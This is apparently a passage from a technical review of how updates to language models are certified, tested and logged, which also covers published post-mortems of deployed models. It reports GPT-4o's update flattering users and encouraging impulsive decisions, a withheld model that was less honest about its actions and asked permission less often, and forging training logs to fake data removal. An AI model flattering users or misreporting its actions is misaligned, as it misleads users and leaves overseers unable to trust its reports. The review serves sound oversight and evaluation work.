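M(p) = ∫₀¹ q^S (1 − q)^(t−S) dq / [p^S (1 − p)^(t−S)]

The denominator is the probability of the observed sequence if the leakage rate is p, and the numerator is the average of that probability over all possible rates. If p is the true rate, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value. The probability that such a ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore reject any rate whose ratio has reached 20. Once the operator has rejected every rate above the limit, the update receives its certificate.

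If no decision has changed, the ratio simplifies to 1 / [(t + 1)(1 − p)^t]. For p = 2%, the ratio reaches 20 after 451 inputs, so an update with no observed leakage gets a 2% certificate.

If the sample size were fixed in advance, 149 inputs would be enough, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Leaving the limit open accounts for most of the extra inputs. For developers who set the limit beforehand, Usama and Qadir give a second test that needs only 172 inputs and also allows continuous monitoring. Updates that do leak need more inputs to certify. In simulations with 1% leakage, a 2% certificate took a median of 2,340 inputs, or 1,070 with the second test.

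Very low limits cannot be met because models do not reproduce their own decisions exactly. Processing the same inputs with a different batch size changes the rounding inside the network, and this alone changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and 0.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

### How much ordinary updates leaked

Usama and Qadir's traffic consisted of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They trained LoRA adapters for medical questions, legal questions, and a policy of classifying science and technology news as business. The table shows one training run per adapter.

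| Model and update | Traffic in scope | Leakage | Share of changed decisions that were in scope | Accuracy change outside scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen, policy | 8.9% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points |
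| Llama, policy | 8.9% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points |

For these updates, including repeat runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. None of the updates qualified for a certificate, even at 5%.

The policy update leaked the most because of a flaw in its training data. In the news questions, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, and training made the model more likely to choose C. More than 80% of its out-of-scope changes were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage to 7.9% on Qwen and 11.4% on Llama, which are fairer figures for this kind of update.

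Training an adapter on 400 false facts from CounterFact went much worse. Every target differed from the model's original answer, so the model learned to avoid its original answers everywhere. This changed 98% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions and pushed its accuracy below chance. Mixing in 400 true facts lowered this leakage to 12.1%. The specialized editors leaked less on Qwen, at 2.4% for MEMIT and 3.6% for AlphaEdit, and both qualified for a 5% certificate. On Llama, they leaked between 7.7% and 18.2%.

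Declaring a more realistic scope would not solve the problem. A short trial run of the same training predicted fairly well which decisions would change, while a description of the update's subject did hardly better than chance. Even using the trial run's predictions, the developer would have to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic to bring leakage down to 5%.

### Anchoring

Across 256 trained models, leakage closely followed the KL divergence on out-of-scope inputs (the rank correlation was 0.94). KL divergence measures how far the candidate's probabilities have moved from the incumbent's:

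KL(p0 ‖ p1) = Σ p0 log(p0 / p1)

The connection is partly mathematical. Suppose the incumbent gives one option a probability g higher than the next. To reverse that order, the two probabilities must together move by at least g, which requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 on that input. A 60% to 40% split can flip at a divergence of 0.02, while a 95% to 5% split needs at least 0.4.

Anchoring keeps this divergence small during training. The developer collects unlabelled prompts, runs the incumbent on them, and adds a penalty whenever the new model's probabilities differ:

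loss = loss on the update's own examples + β × average KL(incumbent ‖ new model) on the anchor prompts

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers have long used such penalties to reduce forgetting. Usama and Qadir tested whether a penalty could bring leakage low enough to certify, and the table gives their results for β = 1. The intended effect is the gain in accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and the increase in science articles filed under business for the policy update.

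| Model and update | Leakage, plain | Leakage, anchored | Intended effect, plain | Intended effect, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 points | +6.9 points |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 points | +84.3 points |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 points | +11.7 points |
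| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 points | +83.9 points |

With β = 10, leakage of the Llama medical update fell further, to 2.5%. With the better value of β for each update, all six met the 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs. Part of the improvement for the policy update came from removing the preference for option C, but anchoring still cut leakage to about a quarter of that in the version trained on shuffled options.

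The more familiar remedies either left too much leakage or removed the intended change. Shrinking the Qwen policy adapter to a quarter of its strength reduced leakage to 4.4% but also cut the intended effect from 83 to 36 points. Strongly penalizing departures from the incumbent on the update's own training prompts left only 2 points of that effect. Such a penalty constrains the model on the prompts where it is supposed to change, but not on the rest of the traffic.

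Anchoring can also reduce how much a model improves. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, plain training improved Qwen by 2.8 points, while anchored training improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchored training is also slower. Fully fine-tuning one of the main models took under three minutes without anchors and over twenty with 64 anchor prompts per step.

The anchor prompts have to resemble the traffic in format, though not necessarily in subject. Multiple-choice questions from other datasets worked nearly as well as questions from the same pool, but ordinary chat text barely helped. Anchoring did not reliably bring Mistral-7B below 5%.

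Usama and Qadir set aside about 12,000 questions while developing the method. They later used these questions to test 13 anchored updates that used full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or models of 1.5 or 72 billion weights. Twelve received a 5% certificate. However, three of the twelve had no measurable effect on the subject they targeted, and an update that changes nothing passes this test most easily.

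### Adding up the leakage of many updates

Small leaks could accumulate over a year of updates. Usama and Qadir prove a limit on this accumulation that makes no assumption about how the updates interfere. Let E1, …, ET be the declared scopes of T successive updates, and let ℓt be the share of all traffic that lies outside Et and on which update t changes the decision. This share is the leakage multiplied by 1 − m, so a limit on leakage also limits ℓt. The bound is

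share of traffic outside every scope on which f0 and fT decide differently ≤ ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓT

The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any input outside all the scopes on which the original model f0 and the current model fT decide differently.
2. The decision must have changed at some update t. If it had stayed the same at every update, f0 and fT would agree.
3. The input lies outside Et, so the change at that update counts towards ℓt.
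4. Every such input therefore belongs to at least one of the T groups of leaked inputs, and the combined size of several groups is at most the sum of their sizes.

Each ℓt is known only up to sampling error, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. The developer therefore divides the permitted error probability α among the tests, allowing 6α/(π²t²) for test t. These shares add up to α over an infinite sequence, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

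To test this, Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal and policy updates, followed by the 400 fact edits with the true facts mixed in. They merged each adapter into the model before training the next.

| | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift outside all scopes after four updates | 19.0% | 4.3% | 41.1% | 5.8% |
| Certified bound from adding the four updates | – | 12.0% | – | 17.6% |
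| Certified bound from comparing f0 with f4 directly | – | 5.2% | – | 6.8% |

The summed bounds are about three times the actual drift, partly because each of the four tests adds its own margin for sampling error. An input whose decision changes twice is also counted twice, even if the second change restores the original decision. A single direct comparison with f0 gives a much tighter bound, but a developer who has not kept f0 can still add up the bounds from the earlier certificates.

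Anchoring reduced the gain from the edits in this sequence from 44.8 points to 32.4 on Qwen and from 60.2 to 51.7 on Llama. The order of the edits mattered less with anchoring. In a second order on Qwen, drift peaked at 56.3% without anchoring and never exceeded 4.1% with it. Usama and Qadir did not repeat either sequence on the reserved questions, so these results are less secure than those for single updates.

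Each update adds its leakage limit to the bound. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer rules anything out. Since rounding noise prevents certificates much below 1%, even very well-contained updates would bring it to 100% after about a hundred.

### Reusing the audit set

A developer can safely reuse an audit set for every update as long as nobody uses the results to choose a model. If a candidate becomes the incumbent because it passed, the next test on the same inputs is biased.

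Suppose a developer trains several candidate updates to the original model, f0, and promotes the one that leaked least on the audit set, f1. The next update, f2, happens to restore f0's decisions. Then f2 differs from f1 exactly where f1 differed from f0, and the developer chose f1 because those differences were rare on the audit set. They may be much more common in other traffic, so the audit set can understate how often f2 and f1 differ.

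Using fresh traffic for each test avoids the problem. The developer can instead reuse the same inputs and allow for every possible sequence of promotions. With four candidates per update and the option of keeping the incumbent, each update has five possible outcomes, which gives 625 sequences after four updates. The developer then divides the error probability for the fourth test by 625. For an update with no observed leakage and a 2% limit, this raises the required sample from about 630 inputs to about 970. Collecting new inputs is simpler, since unlabelled traffic is usually cheap and the developer doesn't need a record of every candidate.

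The developer should also fix the limit and the list of candidates in advance. The published hashes in this study covered the scope but not the limit, so Usama and Qadir made the test that requires a fixed limit stricter by running it as if they were choosing among 16 combinations of candidate and limit.

### What an average can hide

Leakage is an average over all out-of-scope traffic, so an update can completely change a small group of answers and still pass. When Usama and Qadir anchored the adapter trained only on false facts, its leakage on Qwen fell from 98% to 5.3%. But the adapter still changed 89% of the model's answers to questions of the same kind about other subjects. Those questions made up 3.6% of the traffic.

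An earlier modification can disappear in the same way. The 400 fact edits covered 2.2% of traffic. Suppose the developer next trains the medical update, whose scope covers a different 18.4%. If that update undid every edit, its leakage would rise by 2.2 / 81.6, or 2.7 percentage points. An update that otherwise leaked 1.4%, like the anchored medical update on Qwen with β = 10, would then leak about 4.1% and, given enough samples, would still receive a 5% certificate.

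The lifetime bound would not reveal the loss either, because it covers only inputs outside every declared scope, and the edited facts lie inside the scope of the edit. Where the old answer has returned, f0 and fT agree, so comparing them would show no change.

The danger is plausible, since Wen and Zhang found that only 37% of facts edited with ROME survived later instruction training. Anchoring may help if the anchor prompts include the edited facts, because the incumbent already gives the new answers and the penalty would preserve them. In the second sequence on Qwen, the legal and medical updates followed the edits, but the paper reports only the drift, not how many edits remained.

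A developer can protect an earlier change by giving its scope a separate limit. A 5% certificate then requires at least 158 inputs from that scope. If only 2.2% of traffic falls within the scope, collecting those inputs takes about 7,200 ordinary queries. Writing questions from the original edit requests is quicker, but the result then applies to those questions and not to traffic in general.

Such a certificate allows a small loss at every update, and the losses can add up. The better check is therefore to rerun the original tests of earlier edits, removals and refusal fixes after every update.

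### Where the certificates stop working

The certificates depend on the format of the output. One update used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to solve school mathematics problems. It changed only 3.4% of out-of-scope multiple-choice decisions and received a 5% certificate, but it changed the substance of 36% of short-phrase answers to factual questions. Running the unchanged model in different batches changed 6% of those answers. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced the update's rate only to 29%, while adding anchor prompts with short written answers reduced it to 12%.

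Open-ended conversation is even harder to certify. Usama and Qadir had the models answer 2,000 chat prompts, and another language model judged whether two responses had the same substance. Changing the batch size alone changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, so no update could earn a certificate, even at 10%. In a long response, one different word near the beginning can alter everything after it. An auditor has to use the comparisons from the previous section to find changes in this kind of output.

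A certificate also does not show whether the changes are good. The 1.1-point improvement outside the scope of the medical update counts as leakage, and anchoring suppresses helpful changes along with harmful ones. The test does not check changes inside the scope, so an update that made the model answer every medical question wrongly could still pass.

### Testing whether the new model is worse

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, presents a test of this second question, called DISCERN. If two models give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong. A difference in accuracy can therefore come only from inputs on which they disagree:

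|change in error rate| ≤ share of inputs on which the models disagree

Two models that disagree on 0.5% of inputs differ in accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and measuring disagreement takes no labels. If the models disagree too often for this bound to be useful, DISCERN has people label only a random sample of the disagreements. Let ρ be the disagreement rate and ε the largest loss of accuracy the developer will accept. The number of labels needed grows roughly with ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for labeling a random sample of all traffic. At a disagreement rate of 10%, DISCERN needs about a tenth as many labels.

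Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models. Most were simple classifiers trained on features from a fixed image or text network, and 70 were small language models fine-tuned to classify text. With a limit of one percentage point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no labels. When the two models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, testing an acceptable update took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 with random labelling. In the main experiment, DISCERN detected 651 of 660 deliberate losses of at least two points and raised no false alarms.

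The label-free part suits compression, which should not change any decisions. The declared scope of a compression is therefore empty, so leakage equals total disagreement. In the pharmacy example, the compressed model f5 and its predecessor f4 gave different answers to 160 of 1,000 questions. A label-free test with a limit of one point would therefore be inconclusive, and someone would have to label a sample of those questions. For an update that is meant to change decisions, DISCERN does not show where the changes occurred.

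DISCERN extends to a sequence of updates by dividing the permitted error probability among the tests, so that with high probability it never issues a false certificate. However, a correctly certified update can still lose quality, as long as the loss is below the limit. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points could all pass and leave the model nine points worse, so Balachandran's conclusion that the method prevents quality from declining through repeated approvals does not follow. As with leakage, comparing the current model with the original measures the total loss directly.

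The two papers also differ on reusing traffic. Balachandran uses fresh traffic for each test in the proof, but then remarks that tests can share traffic, because the sum of their error probabilities still bounds the overall error probability when the tests are dependent. That bound holds, but each test's own error probability is correct only if its inputs played no part in choosing the models. The example with f0, f1 and f2 shows how this condition can fail when promotion depends on the test, so Usama and Qadir's stricter rule is the right one.

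### Proofs about weights and inputs

Some guarantees rely on limiting the weights rather than testing each new model's decisions. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) presents a method that calculates a safe range for every weight before an update begins. As long as all weights stay within their ranges, the model keeps a stated minimum accuracy on its old task, whatever data or training method the developer uses. If training moves a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

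The method gradually widens the ranges while the worst-case accuracy remains acceptable. It computes that worst case by tracking the highest and lowest possible values through the network, layer by layer. The accuracy guarantee is partly statistical because it relies on a sample of test examples. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the worst-case accuracy on the sample has to be at least 3.9 percentage points above the promised minimum.

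These guarantees can be combined by finding where their ranges overlap. Suppose a weight is now 1.3, the first task is safe if it stays between 0.8 and 1.4, and the second is safe if it stays between 1.2 and 1.9. Any value from 1.2 to 1.4 protects both tasks. The losses do not accumulate across tasks the way leakage limits do. However, each new task can narrow the shared range, and after many tasks there may be little room left to learn anything. An auditor could also check a compressed model by testing whether every rounded weight still lies within its range.

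The method is hard to apply to large models because the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic with every layer, which makes the permitted ranges in the early layers tiny. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a three-layer digit classifier. For a larger image network, they updated only the last layer after the first task. They also tested it on text classifiers that used language models to represent their input.

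In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) switch off part of a network, then use a solver to prove that, for every input in a region, one skill is gone and another remains. Their networks range from a model with two inputs to a two-layer transformer with a width of 64, far narrower than GPT-3.

They also prove that no fixed, finite list of test inputs can establish that a skill is gone everywhere. Given any such list, someone can add three neurons whose combined output is zero at every test input but rises in a narrow gap between two of them. One edited network of this kind passed a test with 40,401 inputs, although the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training produced three similar cases among 160 networks that nobody had designed to deceive.

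This is consistent with the leakage test, which draws inputs at random and guarantees only that changed decisions are rare. For a removal, however, that may not be enough, because if a user can find one prompt that still produces a dangerous recipe, it hardly matters how many other prompts don't.

The proofs require an exact definition of the skill, which exists for adding two numbers but not for "hazardous knowledge". For the two-layer transformer, they also cover only small changes to the numbers that represent the input. Replacing a single token changes those numbers by about 324 times as much as the proof allows.

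Uddin and colleagues can combine proofs about several input regions into one, but only if the proofs are all for the same weights, so the developer has to prove everything again after the next modification. The table compares this guarantee with the other three.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | Largest model tested | After further updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage certificate | Few decisions changed outside the declared scope | 72 billion weights | Leakage limits add up |
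| DISCERN | Accuracy fell by less than a set limit | 1.4 billion weights | Permitted losses add up |
| Safe weight ranges | Accuracy on old tasks stays above a minimum | Image network with 18 layers, only the last one updated after the first task | Ranges overlap and shrink |
| Certified edit | A skill is absent, or present, throughout an input region | Two-layer transformer | A new proof is needed |

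## Reports from deployed models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models that researchers modified to study them. The main public evidence about deployed models is what developers publish after something goes wrong. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

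### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small changes to the training process independently, then combines them in one updated model and evaluates that model for launch. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour.

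The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may together have increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company believed the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

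To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.15 towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three. Zhang and colleagues found failures among agent updates that appeared only when three were combined.

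The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the thumbs signal alone was enough to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the good results for each separate change are weak evidence that the change didn't make the model more sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. OpenAI could test these explanations by training a version with each of the eight on/off combinations of the three named changes and measuring sycophancy in each, but it reports no such experiment.

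### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, so the failure did not come from checking only the parts. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style.

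The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and had been researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this work into a launch test. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

The user trial was poorly suited to filling the gap. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used as a reward. If users approved of flattery in the training data, they would probably approve of it in the trial too.

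OpenAI launched the model because of the user trial results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback requires a saved model but not a diagnosis, so OpenAI could finish it while the cause was still uncertain.

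OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when quantitative results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures should catch a similar failure sooner, but they do not include training versions of the model with individual changes left out, so the cause could remain just as uncertain.

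### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had more success separating causes a year later, after users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), the company attributed the decline to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | In force (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
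| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less verbose answers | Coding quality fell |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. But each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

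Two other details are closer to interference. The word limits caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, which Anthropic does not identify. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. This masking problem can also cause pairwise testing to miss faults.

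The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the same leave-one-out test as for the pharmacy's assistant, but it takes far less work for a prompt because it only requires deleting a line. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines.

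A user can detect such a decline without access to the company's systems. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent more often edited code without reading it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Laurenzo could detect this change from the logs, but Anthropic's account of the three causes relied on its own release history and tests.

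### Faults in serving the model

A model can also appear to have changed when only the systems that run it have changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in those systems. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

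Removing an old patch exposed the third fault. Anthropic had added the patch in December 2024 to work around a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the patch, which had also been hiding a different bug in the code that selects likely tokens. Removing a patch therefore needs its own test, even if the patch no longer seems necessary.

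Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Two of the faults did not affect third-party platforms offering the same models. An auditor who sees a sudden change could therefore send the same prompts through two platforms. A difference in the responses would suggest a serving fault, though agreement would not prove that the weights had changed.

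OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause for the complaints, which began around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model. The team attributed them to gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions increasingly relied on automatic summaries of earlier conversation, and performance fell with each summary. A bug that made the model switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

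The team also ruled out several possible causes. It compared the exact tokens reaching the model over several months and found two extra newline characters, which had no effect. It also tested two months of prompt changes and found no harm. To simplify the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a change on or off for some requests. This was far more practical than testing the flags in combination.

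Tibo's explanation relies partly on ruling out other causes, since the team did not show that the small problems added up to the decline users described. Users had also begun connecting more tools to Codex, which may have made its tasks harder.

### A style reward that spread to later models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew in later models. OpenAI traced it to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select.

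The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for those that did not. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only responses with those instructions received the reward.

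In the leakage test, the declared scope would have been conversations with the Nerdy personality, and the habit leaked out of it. OpenAI suggests that the habit then spread through a loop in which developers trained later models on outputs that contained it. This account is much better supported than the one for GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it.

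The Nerdy personality continued to affect OpenAI's models after it was withdrawn. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. An auditor who looked only at GPT-5.5's current features would have missed their source.

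### Comparisons between successive versions

Developers also compare new models with older ones in system cards, the safety documents that accompany major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai service and left correcting the weights to future training. A company that runs the same model with its own system prompt would presumably not benefit from that change.

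Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. When classifiers detect a request about a restricted subject such as cybersecurity, Fable 5 routes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A test result for one configuration therefore may not hold for the other, and the card states which one each evaluation used.

Sometimes a comparison between models stops a release, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was less lazy but had become worse at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. Training a model to give up less easily might also make it less willing to stop and ask, but comparing finished models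 cannot establish that connection.

### Which failures become public

These cases show that harmful changes can pass both separate and combined tests at large companies, but not how often this happens. GPT-6.1 Astra became public knowledge without ever reaching users, but most of the other cases came to light because users complained. So the failures in this record are likely to be more noticeable than average.

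The time to discovery supports the same conclusion. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's extreme flattery within three days. It first clearly saw the overuse of "goblin" in November 2025 and took several more months to find the source, even though a word is easy to count. A slightly greater willingness to accept a user's false premise has no telltale word to count and could go unnoticed indefinitely.

The number of updates that went well is also unknown. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which often combined many smaller changes, but it did not publish a list of those changes or the test results for each one. Without that information, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or identify which pair of changes might have caused a failure.

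### Which modifications are in service

The published accounts confirm that companies change models in service with further training, system prompts and classifiers, and Apple supports adapters on its devices. The first version of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also described a planned hidden modification that would make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). The possible methods were changes to the prompt, steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activations while it runs) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. The quoted passage does not establish which of these methods Anthropic used.

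Users would have received no notice. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of including an affected request. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. The revised card instead describes a switch to an Opus model.

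There is much less public evidence about fact edits and removals from the weights. In *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, McConnon quotes the IBM researcher Baracaldo on using removal to "patch" a model when something goes wrong, but this describes what the method could do and is not evidence that a product uses it. The OpenAI and Anthropic post-mortems mention neither kind of modification, but this is weak evidence about the companies' general practice because a post-mortem covers only the changes its developer investigated.

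The two companies' handling of known flaws is slightly more informative. For both the goblins and the self-harm conversations, the developer changed the existing model's prompt and planned to correct the training of later models. Neither account describes a targeted repair of the existing weights. A model's answers also do not show how a fact was updated. If a chatbot starts naming a new president correctly, the cause could be an edit, newer training data, a line in the system prompt or a web search.

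## Records and re-evaluation in practice and law

An auditor often cannot tell from the weights how a developer updated a model, because different update histories can produce the same weights. In the two-edit example, solving for both edits together gave the matrix (1, 0.5), and so did making the second edit while protecting the first. An auditor who has only the final matrix would need the developer's records to know which method produced it.

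### Why weights cannot prove a removal

This ambiguity is mostly harmless for fact edits, since identical weights give the same answers, but it matters when the developer has made a promise about data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can prove from the final weights that a developer removed a person's data.

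Their argument relies on the fact that each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model with one weight w has the loss ½(w − x)² on a number x, so that the gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's mean. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the batches (2, 4) and (1, 5) both move the weight to 0.3. If the owner of the 4 asks for its removal, the developer can leave the model unchanged and say it was trained on (1, 5), since training without the 4 could have produced the same weight.

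Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. It also makes a training log unreliable as a record, even if the log contains the saved weights, the batch and the settings for every step. An auditor checks such a log by repeating the steps, and has to accept small deviations because processors round slightly differently. A dishonest developer can therefore take the true log, replace every batch that contains the unwanted example with another that leads to nearly the same weights, and still pass the check.

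They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each step that had used an unwanted picture, they drew random batches from the other pictures and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With 1,000 pictures per batch, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about 0.000001. Drawing from 1,000 of the 60,000 pictures still kept the difference below 0.0001. Large batches make forging easier because their averages resemble each other.

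These experiments forged single steps in one small network, and the accompanying theorem assumes that the developer can keep collecting data and choose the batch size. How easily a developer could forge the log of a large language model is still unknown. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions about the data, that examples that reproduce a given step are so rare that random sampling will almost never find one. This suggests that a forged log would not arise by accident, but it does not rule out that a deliberate search could find such examples.

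A removed example can still influence a model's weights even if other data could have led to the same weights. In the toy example, the developer picked (1, 5) because it has the same effect as (2, 4), so the choice depended on the 4. Honest retraining would probably have ended at a different weight.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that they followed a stated removal algorithm and let someone check it. Cryptography can help with this check. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its data, and adds defences against two known forging methods. But Thudi and colleagues point out that proving which batches a developer used does not show how the developer chose them. The auditor also needs evidence of where the data came from.

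### A log that is hard to rewrite

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, propose a log that covers fine-tuning, adapters and removals in the same way. It uses a hash function, H, whose codes are 256 bits long, so finding two different files with the same code is practically impossible. For each update, the developer

1. computes the hash of the weight change, H(Δθ);
2. writes a record with this hash, the time, a description of the update (its type, data and reason), and the chain code of the previous record;
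3. computes a new chain code from the old one and the new record;
4. adds the record and its chain code to the end of the log.

If μ is the description and ‖ means joining two texts together, the new chain code is

h_t = H(h_(t−1) ‖ H(μ_t ‖ H(Δθ_t) ‖ time_t))

Each code in the log depends on all the earlier ones, so changing an old record changes every code after it. The auditor recomputes the codes from the beginning and rejects the log at the first mismatch. If the developer has saved every version of the model, the auditor can also subtract each version from the next and check the hash of the difference. Without the saved versions, the auditor can only confirm that the records are consistent with each other.

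Li and colleagues tested the log while training a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.2-1B to predict film ratings. Logging all 1,000 training steps increased the training time from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds (5.7%). Each record was 611 bytes, and checking all of them took 0.04 seconds. The researchers deleted, reordered or corrupted records in 60 trials, and the check detected every case.

Almost all the extra time went into hashing, which has to read every changed weight. This is quick for an adapter, but hashing the 140 gigabytes of a fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B at one gigabyte per second would take more than two minutes per step, so a developer would log each finished version instead of every step.

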